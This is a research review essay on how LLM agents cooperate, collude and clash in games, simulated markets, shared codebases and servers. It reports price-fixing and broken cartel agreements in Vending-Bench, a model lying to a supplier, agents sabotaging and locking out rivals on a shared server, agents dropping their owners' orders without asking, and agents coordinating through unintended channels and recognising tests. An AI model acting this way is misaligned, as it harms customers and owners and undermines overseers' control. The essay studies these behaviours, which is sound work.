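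The average score under contracts can hide unequal results. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated. Claude scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues say it was sometimes too nice. Contracts also seem to require more understanding from agents than the alternatives do. In Stag Hunt, an easier game in which mutual cooperation is already stable, the contract was the only arrangement that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

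The last column of the table is calculated by treating the six models as a population in which those that score above average become more common over 1,000 steps. Cooperation rises because models that handle the arrangement badly disappear, not because any model learns. On a server whose users keep choosing different models, the middle column is probably the better guide. The scores in both columns rest on the assumption that the game can observe every action and enforce every contract at no cost.

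### Lower bids for the same network

Agents can also cooperate with no messages and no outside enforcement. In Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents running on Gemini Pro divided up a network's capacity by bidding for it. An agent's share of the network equals its share of the total bids, and it pays what it bid. If the whole network is worth 2 to each of two agents, agent 1 earns

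$$\pi_1 = \frac{2x_1}{x_1 + x_2} - x_1$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the bids. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, get half the network and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but earn 0.9. However, an agent can then raise its own bid to about 0.35 and earn 1.21, which leaves its partner with 0.35. This is the same kind of dilemma as sharing the mine.

When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled on the Nash equilibrium. When the prompt instead described a game of ten rounds and encouraged cooperation, one agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the other only to 0.2. The lower bidder earned about 0.57, noticed that this was still more than the original 0.50, and kept its bid at 0.1 to invite the other to match it. Over successive trials, the pair approached the outcome with the highest joint payoff.

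The study shows that agents can carry out a tacit agreement, but not that they would come up with one unprompted, because the prompt supplied the strategy. It explained that the agents would save money if they all lowered their bids by the same factor. It also recommended signalling with a low bid, matching a partner's low bid and punishing exploitation. With a plainer prompt about many rounds, the agents changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their random opening moves.

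Yao and colleagues also had agents choose quantities in a game where each unit earned less as the total rose. Two agents began at the equilibrium of 5 units each and reached the joint optimum of 3.75 by the fifth round. The researchers then forced one of them to defect by choosing 5.625. Its partner punished the defection by raising its own quantity to 5, then forgave it by returning to 3.75 after the defector cut back to 2.5. Cooperation broke down as the end approached. One agent chose 4.5 in round 9 and a purely selfish best response in the last round.

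With more than two agents, cooperation depended on agents seeing what each of the others did. When they saw only totals, they behaved erratically. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a sense of fairness built into the agents, reasoning that an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. Another explanation is that an agent can't tell from a total who broke the agreement, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

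The agents' gain from bidding low comes entirely from the network operator. The operator receives 1 in total from two bids of 0.5, but only 0.2 from two bids of 0.1. The agents use the whole network either way and value it equally, so the low bids just transfer 0.8 from the operator to them. Yao and colleagues call the result a social optimum because they count only the bidders' payoffs, but the operator could reasonably call it collusion.

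### A price floor undercut by a cent

Vending-Bench tests agreements that the agents make themselves and nobody enforces. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and the developers score it by its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines in the same place and can write to each other. A round from July 2026 put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a busy tourist street. According to Inc. Russia, the models knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. They could complain to the management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

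GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, which was 65 cents above cost. Once its rivals had agreed, it broke the agreement by cutting its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched the price. Sol then asked the management to intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it for breaking the agreement.

A rough calculation shows why matching the lower price was a weak sanction. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. At the agreed price floor, each seller earns 19.50 dollars a day. If Sol undercuts the others, it sells all 90 bottles and earns 57.60 dollars, 38.10 more. If its rivals then match its price and nobody undercuts again, Sol earns 19.20 dollars a day, only 30 cents less than under the agreement. It would take 127 days for that loss to cancel its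 one-day gain. If the others cut their prices to cost instead, Sol would lose its gain within two days, but they would also earn nothing.

Inc. Russia and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both report, based on Andon Labs' account, that Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Neither report gives the number of agreements each model made, so these counts do not show that Opus was the least reliable partner. Opus made or joined many agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games.

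Opus also tried to create its own sanctions. It began selling goods wholesale, offered its rivals discounts if they kept their retail prices at a level that benefited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic reports that Opus noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

The models knew they were in a simulation, and according to Inc. Russia, the researchers see the results more as individual observations than as a basis for ranking the models' reliability. The September results show that the behaviour can change between versions. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part. Its rivals in four arena games, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of those games with an average balance of $10,530. But Opus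 5.5 was not honest in all its dealings. It told one supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35.

### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources without a central owner. She compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which their users had run for centuries, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share. The examples on the right illustrate these conditions in a game world.

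| Condition | Example among agents |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and who may use it | A list of the agents allowed to fish |
| Rules that suit local conditions | A quota that falls when the stock falls |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | Agents propose and vote on quotas |
| Monitors who answer to the users | A log of every catch that all can check |
| Sanctions that start small and grow | A warning, then a fine, then exclusion |
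| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | An arbiter that rules within a round |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | The agents' owners honour the quota |
| Layers of organisation for larger systems | Rules for each lake, and others for the river that joins them |

Ostrom drew these conditions from human communities, so they are a source of ideas for agents but not an established method. They help identify what was missing on the tourist street, where the sellers could see one another's prices but the management that was supposed to hear disputes never settled any. CoopEval, by contrast, let agents vote on their own rules and enforced the result perfectly.

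The condition on sanctions is also a reason to avoid grim trigger, which punishes even the smallest breach as heavily as possible. Heavy punishment backfired among language models in a study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where penalties from its peers led an o1-mini agent to stop contributing to a public good. A small fine might have persuaded it to contribute more, but the researchers didn't test that.

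The conditions in the list help an agreement last, but they don't ensure that it is good for anyone outside it. Clear membership, reliable monitoring and graded penalties would help a price cartel last longer for the same reasons they help an agreement to share a fishery.

### When keeping the agreement is the failure

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each could buy the same goods at the same wholesale price of 10 and had to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such a market, Bertrand competition, sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

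Repetition can make such a floor stable. Suppose $N$ sellers share a total profit of $M$ per round at the agreed price. A seller that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of $M$ once, after which the price falls to cost for good. Keeping the agreement is at least as profitable if

$$\frac{M/N}{1-\delta} \ge M, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

For a price-fixing agreement to hold, three sellers need at least a two-thirds chance of another round, and eight need at least 87.5%. Price fixing should therefore be harder with more sellers, but Anthropic does not report whether eight agents kept to their price floors less well than three.

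When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because competition would also bring identical sellers to the same price, close to their cost of 10. Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the matched price was, which would help distinguish the two. If it was well above cost, banning private messages would not be enough to prevent a cartel.

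A harvest quota also restrains competition, and agents can enforce it with the same promises and sanctions. The difference is in how it affects everyone, including people outside the agreement. In the earlier pond example, five agents that race to empty the pond catch 100 fish in all, while a quota of 10 each lets them catch 600 over the year. People who want to buy fish benefit too, because the restraint lets the stock grow back.

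Bottles in a vending machine don't reproduce. Suppose each bottle costs the seller 1.50 dollars, and four customers would pay up to 3.00, 2.50, 2.00 and 1.80 dollars. At a price of 1.50, all four buy one, and the bottles are worth a total of 3.30 dollars more to them than they paid. At a minimum price of 2.15, only two buy. The sellers gain 1.30 dollars and the customers lose 2.10. The difference of 80 cents is the value lost because the other two customers no longer buy.

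An agreement called a quota can work like a cartel. If the five agents limited themselves to 5 fish each to drive up the price, they would leave 75 in the pond, and the stock would grow back only to 100. They would give up 25 fish a month without making the stock any safer. The low bids for the network are harder to classify because they waste nothing and only move money from the operator to the agents. They still fit Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion, since the operator has good reason to oppose them.

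Agreements to limit fishing need the same enforcement tools as cartels, so designers can't prevent cartels just by making agreements harder to enforce. A public record of each agent's actions helps a group catch overfishing, but it also helps sellers catch a rival that cuts its price. Hiding individual actions disrupted cooperation in Yao and colleagues' experiments and might weaken a cartel too, but customers need to see prices. The agents or their supervisors therefore have to judge how an agreement affects outsiders. Opus 5.5's refusals to fix prices are encouraging, but an agent that refused all mutual restraint would avoid cartels and still deplete the lake's fish. Offering the same model both a price floor and a sustainable quota would test whether it can tell them apart.

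## Do results from games hold for agents on shared servers and codebases?

Suppose a company wants fifty agents to work in one repository, the store that holds a project's code and its history. It has seen agents run by a certain model share fish sensibly in a simulated lake, so it picks that model for the repository. The choice rests on three premises:

1. The game has the same structure as the work, so both call for the same behaviour.
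2. The behaviour comes from the model, not from the game's prompt or harness.
3. The behaviour persists when the tools are real and mistakes have consequences.

If any of these assumptions is false, the inference fails. For example, an agent might limit its catch in a fishing game under every prompt and harness but still overwrite its teammates' code.

### Is a repository like a shared base?

The main reason to doubt that results from games hold for shared codebases is that agents can copy code. A miner in a game removes ore from the patch, but a coding agent usually works on its own copy of the project and merges its changes with everyone else's later. If it deletes a teammate's function, the repository's history still holds the old version, so there is no close counterpart to an orchard that players have stripped bare. Computing time is more plausibly scarce, as in Anthropic's job-queue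 experiment.

Game results about interference carry over better. An agent that edits its own copy of the code for an hour is working from an outdated version of the project, like the two agents that each found the conveyor belt free. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University and the software company SAP, tested this with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same code, and they could message each other at any time. The features were compatible, but the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77.3% of tasks. The researchers merged the two agents' changes and counted a task as solved only if both features passed their tests.

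Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't raise the success rate. The agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines but never discussed the values their functions would use.

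Some pairs could not even keep their edits to separate lines. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict, but the partner went ahead anyway. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures and attributed 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had told them, 32% to broken promises and 26% to poor communication.

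Larger teams did worse, as in MineCollab. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Extrapolating from the two-agent rate, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four if each agent contributed one feature and failed only through its own independent mistakes. It would be about 32% and 10% if failures came only from clashes between pairs of agents, with each pair equally and independently likely to clash. The observed rates lie between these estimates.

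### Poor teamwork or missing information?

The lone agent in CooperBench could read both feature descriptions, so part of the gap may come from information the paired agents lacked. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on this and uses newer models. It has 155 pairs of requests, each pair as if from two developers who hadn't consulted each other. One request in every pair came from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of coding tasks. The researchers wrote the other request for 27 of the pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated it for the remaining 128. "Contradictory" requests change the same code in ways that clash if merged mechanically, although a joint solution exists. "Complementary" requests produce two parts that must fit together.

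These are the shares of pairs in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
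| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Much of the gap closed when each agent could read the other's request. This suggests that the agents could reconcile their work but seldom got the information they needed by asking. However, the researchers also told these agents to solve both problems together. On contradictory requests, the agents used 2.7 times as many tokens as the lone agent, so some may have done the whole job twice.

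The failures resemble those of agents sharing a base in a game. When two agents worked at once, 58% of the contradictory failures involved two sets of changes that each passed their own tests but failed in every combination. Taking turns recovered most of the loss, but would hardly be practical for a hundred agents. A list of claimed jobs seems to help too. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave coding agents a shared log for claiming work, and the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%. Sarkar built the tool, so the result needs an independent check.

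Showing agents a record of earlier work did harm in the repository, though it looks like a sensible way to make them more careful in a shared game base. When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents the history of earlier edits, the share of hand-offs in which the second agent overwrote the first's work rose from 15% to 30%. The agents compared the earlier edits with their own instructions and took them for failed attempts at the same job. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

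### Eighty agents in one repository

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test with far more agents. It told swarms of up to 80 to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a repository for 12 hours. To add code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the main version.

Anthropic measured how many pull requests the agents merged and how far they shared files. The sharing score is the proportion of an agent's files that others wrote, with more weight on files where the agent wrote more itself. Suppose an agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in one file and 20 of the 100 in another. Its score is

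$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

An agent that never shares a file scores zero.

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most stayed unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while its agents often shared files.

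Keeping to separate files can be good teamwork. The four agents that killed the Ender Dragon worked mostly in different places. But the code in separate files still has to work together, and a clean merge does not guarantee that. In 53% of the complementary failures that Mediratta and colleagues examined, the changes merged without conflict but were inconsistent in something like a function's name or the form of its data.

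Neither of Anthropic's measures shows whether the swarm built anything good, and all the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had incomprehensible interfaces. Sonnet 5's sharing may have been an advance in coordination, but there is no evidence that it produced a better game.

Swarms did better on work that splits into independent parts. In another experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, using a forum and reviewing one another's findings. In the core code, they found roughly as many flaws per token as agents searching independently. An agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil a teammate's work. Swarms' performance therefore seems to depend more on whether the parts of a job must fit together than on whether the job is a game.

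### Does the behaviour belong to the model?

Even if a game resembles work on a shared server or codebase, its result may reflect the prompt more than the model. In DPBench, one added instruction ended Gemini's deadlocks. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' behavior in repeated games also varies with the language of the prompt.

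There is good evidence that the choice of model also affects cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models the same prompts in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in prompts can't explain that spread, but other prompts could change which models cooperate more.

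Affonso found that the developer was the best predictor of cooperation, but models from the same developer still varied widely. OpenAI's models cooperated between 1.5% and 53.7% of the time, Google's between 8.3% and 56.8%, and Anthropic's between 39.3% and 71.5%. Cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's fast models, but fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in newer versions of OpenAI's small models. The 1.5% figure is for a very small model, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A company that tests one version and deploys the next may get quite different behaviour.

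An average can also hide when an agent stops cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the first nine of ten rounds, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) argues for testing agents under systematically varied conditions, because a test in a single setting can't show whether an agent is responding to incentives or following a fixed habit.

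Mediratta and colleagues also varied the harness, by running three open-weight models in two coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. These are success rates on contradictory requests:

| Model | One agent, Claude Code | One agent, Codex | Two unaware agents, Claude Code | Two unaware agents, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 48% | 66% | 15% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46% | 68% | 12% | 26% |
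| GLM 5.3 Flash | 71% | 60% | 16% | 25% |

Two agents unaware of each other did far worse than one agent in all six combinations of model and harness, so that finding does not depend on a particular harness. The ranking of models does, since GLM working alone came first in Claude Code and last in Codex. A general weakness of paired agents can therefore carry over to a new harness even if the ranking does not.

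### When a model suspects a test

Points in a game have no value outside it, and an AI agent may recognise this. It might then cooperate to make a good impression, or compete harder because nobody gets hurt. In either case, its behaviour in the game would be a poor guide to how it behaves when its work has real consequences.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) counted how often models playing a cooperation game mentioned being in a test or an artificial scenario. GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of its responses in the basic game and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the prompt stated that the game was an evaluation, the rates rose only to 46% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test or an artificial scenario in 4 of 400 responses.

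Models evidently don't always mention a test they are aware of, so these rates are minimums for how often they recognise one. If GLM mentions a test it has recognised by itself as often as one it has been told about, it recognised the basic game in about 41% of responses (19 divided by 46). The same calculation gives 14% for Claude. It doesn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which hardly ever mentions the evaluation even when told about it. These figures don't show whether recognising the test changed how the models played.

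More realistic tools remove part of the problem. An agent on a working server types commands instead of choosing between options labelled J and F, and its actions can have effects that the designer didn't list.

### Three incompatible orders for one server

Anthropic ran such a test in August 2026. It told three copies of a model, each on its own machine, to rewrite the same Python program on a fourth machine. Each agent had to move the program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

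With every model, the agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They undid and blocked one another's work, disguised some of their own programs and, in many runs, cut off other agents' access to the server. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In others, all but one agent gave up. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that every agent accepted.

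A high cooperation score in a prisoner's dilemma is not enough reason to choose a model for a shared server. Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of the 25 models in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, and Sonnet 4.6 was close behind, but these two escalated most in Anthropic's server test. The likely reason is that models in the game are told about another player and offered cooperation as one of two choices, whereas an agent on the server had to work out that the obstacle was another agent with its own orders. Anthropic tested only its own models on the server, so the comparison doesn't show that game rankings are worthless.

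Another limitation is that the 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then later restored their access and made peace. More capable agents can make peace, but they can also win by force sooner, and on a real server the lockout could have done its damage before access was restored.

A truce may not suit the agents' owners either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The losers then abandoned their orders, which ended the fight, but two of the three owners would have lost their project without being asked. In other runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide, which seems better.

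Anthropic assigned the incompatible orders, so the figures don't measure how often such conflicts arise in use. It designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in a real deployment but doesn't report how common that behaviour is. As in the smelter example, telling the agents about one another at the start would show how much of the fighting came from misunderstanding.

### Six games and a science report

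The most direct test of the whole inference measures the same models in games and then at work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, did this with 41 open-weight models. They used six games, each with two groups that were usually of five agents:

- In Weakest-Link, each agent chooses an effort, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest one.
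- In Collective Risk, the agents must contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or risk losing their savings.
- In the public-goods game, agents keep tokens or put them in a pool for their own group or for everybody.
- In the common-pool game, agents take tokens from a stock, and what they leave grows. The fifth game is the same but lets agents pay to fine members of their own group.
- In O-Ring, agents withdraw units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and one poor worker can ruin the result.

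The same models then worked in teams on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents prepared the data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote the report. The teams shared one budget, which paid for every model call. The data covered animal populations, faulty sensors, medical markers or resource mapping, and the researchers knew the correct findings. They ran more than 17,000 simulations, and another language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, scored the reports.

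The table shows how much a report's score, from 0 to 1, is predicted to change when a model's game measure is one standard deviation higher:

| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective Risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Public goods: contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Common pool: amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (may be zero) |
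| Common pool with fines: amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| O-Ring: amount withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

The analysis controlled for model size, whether the model reasoned at length, and benchmark scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. It also controlled for the task, budget and team size. The games still predicted the scores, but less simply than the paper's title may suggest. Models that gave more to their own group in the public-goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports. Only O-Ring withdrawal predicted worse results on all three measures.

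Even that result is hard to interpret as greed. In O-Ring, a worker's quality is a tenth of what it withdraws, and both groups must reach an output of 50. If all ten agents withdraw 6 units from the pool of 200, each group produces

$$1000 \times \frac{200-60}{200} \times 0.6^5 \approx 54$$

and the project succeeds. If they withdraw 5 each, the output is only 23 and everyone loses. So withdrawing more than 6 is wasteful, but withdrawing less is no help to the team. The fitted line nevertheless predicts better reports from a model that withdraws 2 units than from one that withdraws 6.

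The large figures for the two common-pool games probably don't mean much separately, because a model that takes a lot in one version is likely to take a lot in the other. The two effects nearly cancel, so a model that is one standard deviation higher in both has a predicted quality only 0.13 higher.

These estimates also come from only 41 models. Kumar and colleagues had 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model's game scores are the same in every condition. The published formula has no term for other traits that a model keeps across conditions, so the reported intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers claim a predictive association, not a cause. A harder test would fit the formula to some model families and use it to predict the reports of the others.

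The study also prompted some agents to think about what the others believed and intended, which comes closer to testing cause. In the games, the prompting moved play towards the best joint outcome. In the science task, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. A prompt that improves play in games may therefore do little to improve agents' work outside them.

The study also covers only part of the work on a shared codebase. Its teams mostly worked one after another, so they rarely had to merge simultaneous edits. None of the 41 models was a leading commercial one. The games may still be useful for a first screening, since about 20 simulations give a stable profile and take roughly as long as three runs of the science task.

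### Incidents and everyday records

Incidents outside games show that agents can cause harm together when they use real tools. Anderson's review *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes three. OpenAI agents coordinated through unintended channels while attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mythos 5 agents pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code, and coordinated through public repositories. A hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for Claude agents.

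The first two cases began as safety tests but reached real outsiders, so an agent's behaviour does not always stay within the test. But OpenAI had switched off monitoring and used models with weakened refusals, and in the third case people directed the agents. None of the three shows agents from different owners fighting over ordinary work. The agents in these cases also cooperated too much, while those in the coding studies cooperated too little. This difference may again depend on whether the agents' work has to fit together, because an agent can use a weakness that another has found without matching its work to anyone else's.

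Repository records are a better source for everyday friction between agents. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. Simultaneous work is therefore common, which supports using games in which agents act at the same time.

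*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges for 747 pairs of pull requests made by AI agents. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. The pairs came from different projects, and some projects produce more conflicts than others, so the gap may not mean that mixed teams coordinate worse. In a comparison of pairs within the same 60 repositories, the rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, and the difference could have been chance ($p = 0.078$). The replays also count only conflicts in the text of the code, so they miss changes that merge cleanly and then fail to work together. They can't show how often agents lock one another out of a server.
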